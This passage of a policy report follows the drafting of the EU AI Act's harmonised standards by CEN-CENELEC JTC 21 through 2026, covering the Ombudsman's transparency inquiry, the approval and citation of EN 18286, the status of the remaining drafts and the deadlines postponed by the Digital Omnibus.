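Corporate Europe Observatory had first asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of the working group on operational aspects. The Commission replied that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the affiliations. In its complaint, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission to publish the affiliations, open minutes and working documents to the public, and make consultants disclose their clients. It also asked for a better balance of interests, under rules similar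 to those for the Commission's expert groups.

The legal argument relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and referred to the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of the work. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing the harmonised standards at issue.

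The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened her inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Commission had denied responsibility for the standardisation process and its outcomes. She found this difficult to reconcile with recent case law.

The Commission replied on 12 February 2026 that the complainant had quoted it incompletely, and accepted that it must monitor the process in detail. It resisted the demands for openness on three grounds:

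- Drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, since standards have no legal effects before citation.
- Publishing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.
- Members of the Commission's expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The same rule in JTC 21 would exclude companies that provide AI systems, and with them much of the technical expertise.

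The third argument is sound, but it does not address the request for a public list of affiliations, which would not exclude anyone.

Anjinho was not satisfied on this point either. On 30 April 2026, in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she credited the Commission with clarifying how it monitors the work and promotes inclusion. But the Court had ruled only on finished and approved standards, leaving open whether the public interest extends to agendas, minutes and participant lists. She asked for a meeting by mid-June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more transparency from the standards bodies.

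Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration. According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and was working to increase civil society's participation. It also reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to press for more transparent procedures, and made several suggestions. Her office announced the outcome in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

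The summary does not mention the drafting group or the skipped vote, and the finding does not establish whether the Boards broke their own rules. The suggestions are not binding, but they address one of the main uncertainties about the October package, which is whose interests were represented in the group that finished the six drafts. Outsiders could check this if CEN and CENELEC published their experts' affiliations.

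## What happened to the standards by December 2026

In 2026, CEN and CENELEC finished one requested standard, on quality management, which went through a Formal Vote. All the others were still under development, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated on 21 October 2026. So a year after the Technical Boards allowed direct publication, CEN and CENELEC had not published any requested standard that way. They do not appear to have announced any change to the package in or after March 2026.

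### The quality management standard

The working group agreed unanimously on the text of prEN 18286 on 14 October 2025, and the Enquiry opened about two weeks later. A positive vote would have let CEN and CENELEC publish the draft in the first months of 2026 and leave the comments for the next edition.

The vote was negative. ETUC reported in February 2026 that the draft had missed both of CEN's thresholds, for the number of members in favour and for the population they represent. So more than 45% of the votes cast must have been against it, and the countries opposed must have had more than 35% of the total population of the countries that voted. Countries outside the European Economic Area cannot have blocked the draft by themselves, because a draft passes if the members inside the area approve it.

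The members' reasons for their votes are not public. The promise of direct publication may have lost the draft some votes, because members who broadly liked it but wanted errors corrected had good reason to vote no. The Enquiry also produced 1,288 comments, so the draft may simply have needed more work.

JTC 21 then dealt with the comments before publication, as the ordinary rules require. The project editor proposed a resolution for each one, and the working group scheduled a meeting in London from 2 to 6 March for requests to reconsider those proposals. Limiting the meeting to disputed points was the only practical way to finish in a week, since discussing all 1,288 comments in five eight-hour days would have left less than two minutes for each.

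The Formal Vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to the standard's catalogue entry, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). That was 14 weeks after the London meeting, too little time for a second 12-week Enquiry followed by a vote, so the committee must have sent the revised text straight to the Formal Vote. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* confirms the June approval and credits ANEC, the consumer organisation, with contributing from the beginning.

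CEN and CENELEC announced the publication of EN 18286:2026 on 30 July (*EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). The Commission then cited the standard in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The citation took effect on 14 October 2026, exactly a year after the working group's agreement, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). European Parliament Research says the standard was published in October, but this seems to be the month it was cited.

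| Step for EN 18286 | Date | Weeks since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Working group agreement | 14 October 2025 | |
| End of the Enquiry | 22 January 2026 | 14 |
| End of the Formal Vote | 11 June 2026 | 20 |
| Publication announced | 30 July 2026 | 7 |
| Citation takes effect | 14 October 2026 | 11 |

Resolving the comments and holding the Formal Vote took 20 weeks, compared with 42 weeks in the earlier example of the ordinary route. JTC 21 therefore saved 22 weeks while keeping both steps. Direct publication would have saved up to 16 more weeks, assuming the usual four-week consultation on skipping the vote, but readers would have received a text that the members had just rejected in its existing form.

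The Commission also moved quickly, taking about 11 weeks from the announcement of publication to the citation, compared with an average of 0.7 years (about 36 weeks) for standards in all fields in 2026.

Authorities now presume that a provider that follows EN 18286 meets the parts of Article 17 that the standard covers. The European Commission explains in its published answers on AI standards that this presumption puts the burden on public authorities to disprove conformity. The company that sells software for ranking job applicants can follow EN 18286 when it sets up its internal procedures, but it still has no harmonised standard for human oversight, accuracy or the quality of its data.

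### The Copenhagen calendar and the drafting group

JTC 21 received a new delivery calendar at the Copenhagen plenary in November 2025. According to ETUC, its guiding principle was that "comment resolution phases will be strictly timeboxed". The calendar's key also lists comment resolution meetings and a stage called "Final Validation". The committee was therefore still planning time for comments a month after the Boards had decided to postpone those from the Enquiry. However, the comments it planned to resolve may not have been Enquiry comments, because working groups also resolve comments on their own drafts before the Enquiry.

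The chair's implementation plan is not public, so the best evidence of how JTC 21 applied the measures is what happened to the drafts over the following winter.

Both trustworthiness drafts were very likely among the six that the Boards wanted a small drafting group to finish, but ETUC's February newsletter describes ordinary working group procedures for them, with short deadlines. For prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight, the editor answered the comments in December. Experts could request reconsideration until 4 January, and the group reviewed the requests on 7 and 9 January. It then sent what ETUC called "the final Working Group version" to the Commission. The draft on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, went through the same steps about three weeks later. For the drafts on datasets and bias, experts held a three-day hybrid workshop in Delft in early January.

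Neither the December nor the February newsletter mentions a drafting group, so JTC 21 may never have formed one. Alternatively, a few experts may have written the revised texts while the working groups kept the right to contest them, which would have addressed much of the project leaders' objection. Either way, experts in the working group on the trustworthiness drafts had more say than the Boards' phrase "for information and final comments" suggested.

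ETUC wrote in February that work on the AI Act standards had "accelerated significantly" since December. The short deadlines probably helped. The trustworthiness group, which was working on prEN 18229-1, cleared its reconsideration requests in two days of meetings. The risk management group had needed months to clear at least 400, but ETUC did not report how many the trustworthiness group received.

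The pause on new projects had a more limited effect. The draft on the competence of AI ethicists continued and passed its Enquiry. Its working group planned a discussion on 12 February of the comments received, less than two weeks after the group's last meeting on accuracy and robustness. By July, CEN and CENELEC had published the standard as EN 18274:2026, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's quality and standards portal. It was ready before the standards for nine of the ten subjects in the Commission's request.

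### The Commission's assessment before the Enquiry

The European Commission promised in Copenhagen that HAS assessments would take place before each draft's Enquiry. These are meant to find problems while they are still easy to fix. The Commission told the Ombudsman that when it relied on outside consultants, faults discovered late had commonly led to rejections or further revisions.

After the Commission reviewed the cybersecurity draft in autumn 2025, the drafting team aimed to issue a new version before Christmas and resolve the comments on it by the end of January 2026. The review therefore delayed the start of the Enquiry by at least a couple of months. The delay would have been longer if CEN and CENELEC had published the original draft and the Commission had then refused to cite it. ETUC's February newsletter does not report a new version, and in July the standard was still a draft,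 prEN 18282.

The early assessment also added a stage at which each draft could be delayed. By mid-February 2026 the Commission had received the risk management draft, prEN 18228, and prEN 18229-1, and was about to receive prEN 18229-2. JTC 21 had planned to open the Enquiry on prEN 18229-1 on 23 January, but in February ETUC still described the draft as awaiting the launch. The risk management draft was also waiting for approval of a revised scope, and a faster working group could do little about either delay.

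By July, JTC 21 had split prEN 18229-1 into three drafts, one each on logging, transparency and human oversight. The Commission had received the combined text in January, so it could have begun its assessment before the split. It is not clear whether the Commission asked for the change. Three shorter documents may be easier to finish, and a dispute over human oversight would no longer delay the rules on logging. However, each document needs its own Enquiry vote.

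The split also makes the numbering confusing. In July, prEN 18229-2 was the draft on transparency, and Portail Qualité listed no separate draft on accuracy and robustness. The list covers only major projects, so the accuracy and robustness draft may have continued under another number.

A good result before the Enquiry does not guarantee citation. The European Commission says it will also review the substance of each standard after publication. This second review is necessary when a committee revises its draft in response to comments, as JTC 21 did with EN 18286.

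The Commission has also awarded CEN and CENELEC several grants for the AI Act standards. Such grants can pay for secretariat support and for outside experts who fill gaps in technical knowledge. The Commission had complained in Copenhagen about a shortage of expertise, which grants address more directly than the drafting group could.

### Status of the requested standards

The planned dates below come from ETUC's December 2025 newsletter. Except for EN 18286, the statuses come from the newsletter's February 2026 edition and Portail Qualité's July data sheet.

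| Standard | AI Act | Plan in late 2025 | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Article 17 | Enquiry until 22 January 2026 | Published in July 2026, cited in October 2026 |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Article 9 | Draft finished by mid-December 2025 | Sent to the Commission after completion in December; still a draft in July |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1) | Articles 12, 13 and 14 | Enquiry from 23 January 2026 | Sent to the Commission in January; three separate drafts by July |
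| Accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2) | Article 15(3) and (4) | Enquiry from 11 February 2026 | About to go to the Commission in February; not listed separately in July |
| Datasets (prEN 18284) | Article 10 | Working draft by early 2026 | Due to go to the Commission by 15 June; still a draft in July |
| Bias (prEN 18283) | Article 10 | Working draft by early 2026 | Due to go to the Commission by 15 June; still a draft in July |
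| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | Article 15(5) | Redraft by Christmas, comments resolved by end of January 2026 | Still a draft in July |
| Conformity assessment (prEN 18285) | Article 43 | Draft in December, Enquiry by February 2026 | Still a draft in July |
| AI system logging (ISO/IEC 24970) | Article 12 | Enquiry until 10 February 2026 | Still under development in July |
| Computer vision (prEN 18281) | Article 15(3) | Comments on working draft until 17 December 2025 | Still a draft in July |
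| Language systems (ISO/IEC 23282) | Article 15(3) | Comments on committee draft until 12 December 2025 | Approved with comments by February; still under development in July |

Portail Qualité does not separate drafts that experts are still writing from drafts that have reached or passed the Enquiry, so some of these standards may be much closer to publication than others. European Parliament Research's October update shows only that none of them had been published by then.

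Most of the set could therefore meet the Boards' target of the fourth quarter of 2026 only if several standards appeared in the last weeks of the year. If the dataset and bias drafts both reached the Commission on 15 June and passed a 35-day assessment, and CEN and CENELEC then prepared them as quickly as prEN 18286, a 12-week Enquiry would have ended in late October. With four weeks for the decision to skip the Formal Vote and about a month for ratification, the two standards would have been ready around 23 December. Resolving any comments would have pushed them into 2027.

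In the meantime, JTC 21 is preparing a technical report, prCEN/CLC/TR 18347, on how the standards fit together. ETUC explained that the report would give companies an idea of the expected structure and requirements if the standards were late. The Commission reviewed the report before the Enquiry on it, but it was also still a draft in July. It can help a company plan, but it gives no presumption of conformity.

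### The new legal deadlines

On 19 November 2025, during the Copenhagen plenary, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Under the proposal, providers and deployers would have to follow the AI Act's high-risk rules only once support tools, including harmonised standards, were available. ETUC reported at the time that the proposal was not expected to change JTC 21's work much.

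The Parliament and the Council adopted the AI part as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026 and published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before the high-risk rules had been due to apply. Recital 2 of the regulation lists "the delayed preparation of standards" among the causes of a heavier compliance burden than lawmakers had expected.

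European Parliament Research gives these new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as hiring and education. This is 16 months later than before.
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products, which Annex I covers.

These calendar dates give companies more certainty than a start date that depends on when the standards are ready, but they also leave companies with more of the risk. If JTC 21 is late again, the rules will apply without the standards unless lawmakers change the dates once more.

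The postponement weakens but does not remove the case for direct publication. In October 2025, every month saved would have reduced the period in which companies had to comply without standards. Now some standards can go through the full procedure and still be published before the rules apply.

EN 18286 gives a rough idea of which ones. It was cited about 50 weeks after its Enquiry opened. At the same pace, a draft would have to enter its Enquiry by 18 December 2026 to go through comment resolution and a Formal Vote and be cited by 2 December 2027. If direct publication saved 16 weeks, the latest entry date would be about 9 April 2027. The shortcut therefore matters most for drafts that enter their Enquiry between those two dates, though companies would still want the standard some months before the rules apply, to adapt their systems. For AI in regulated products, a draft could enter its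 Enquiry as late as mid-August 2027 and still follow the ordinary route in time.
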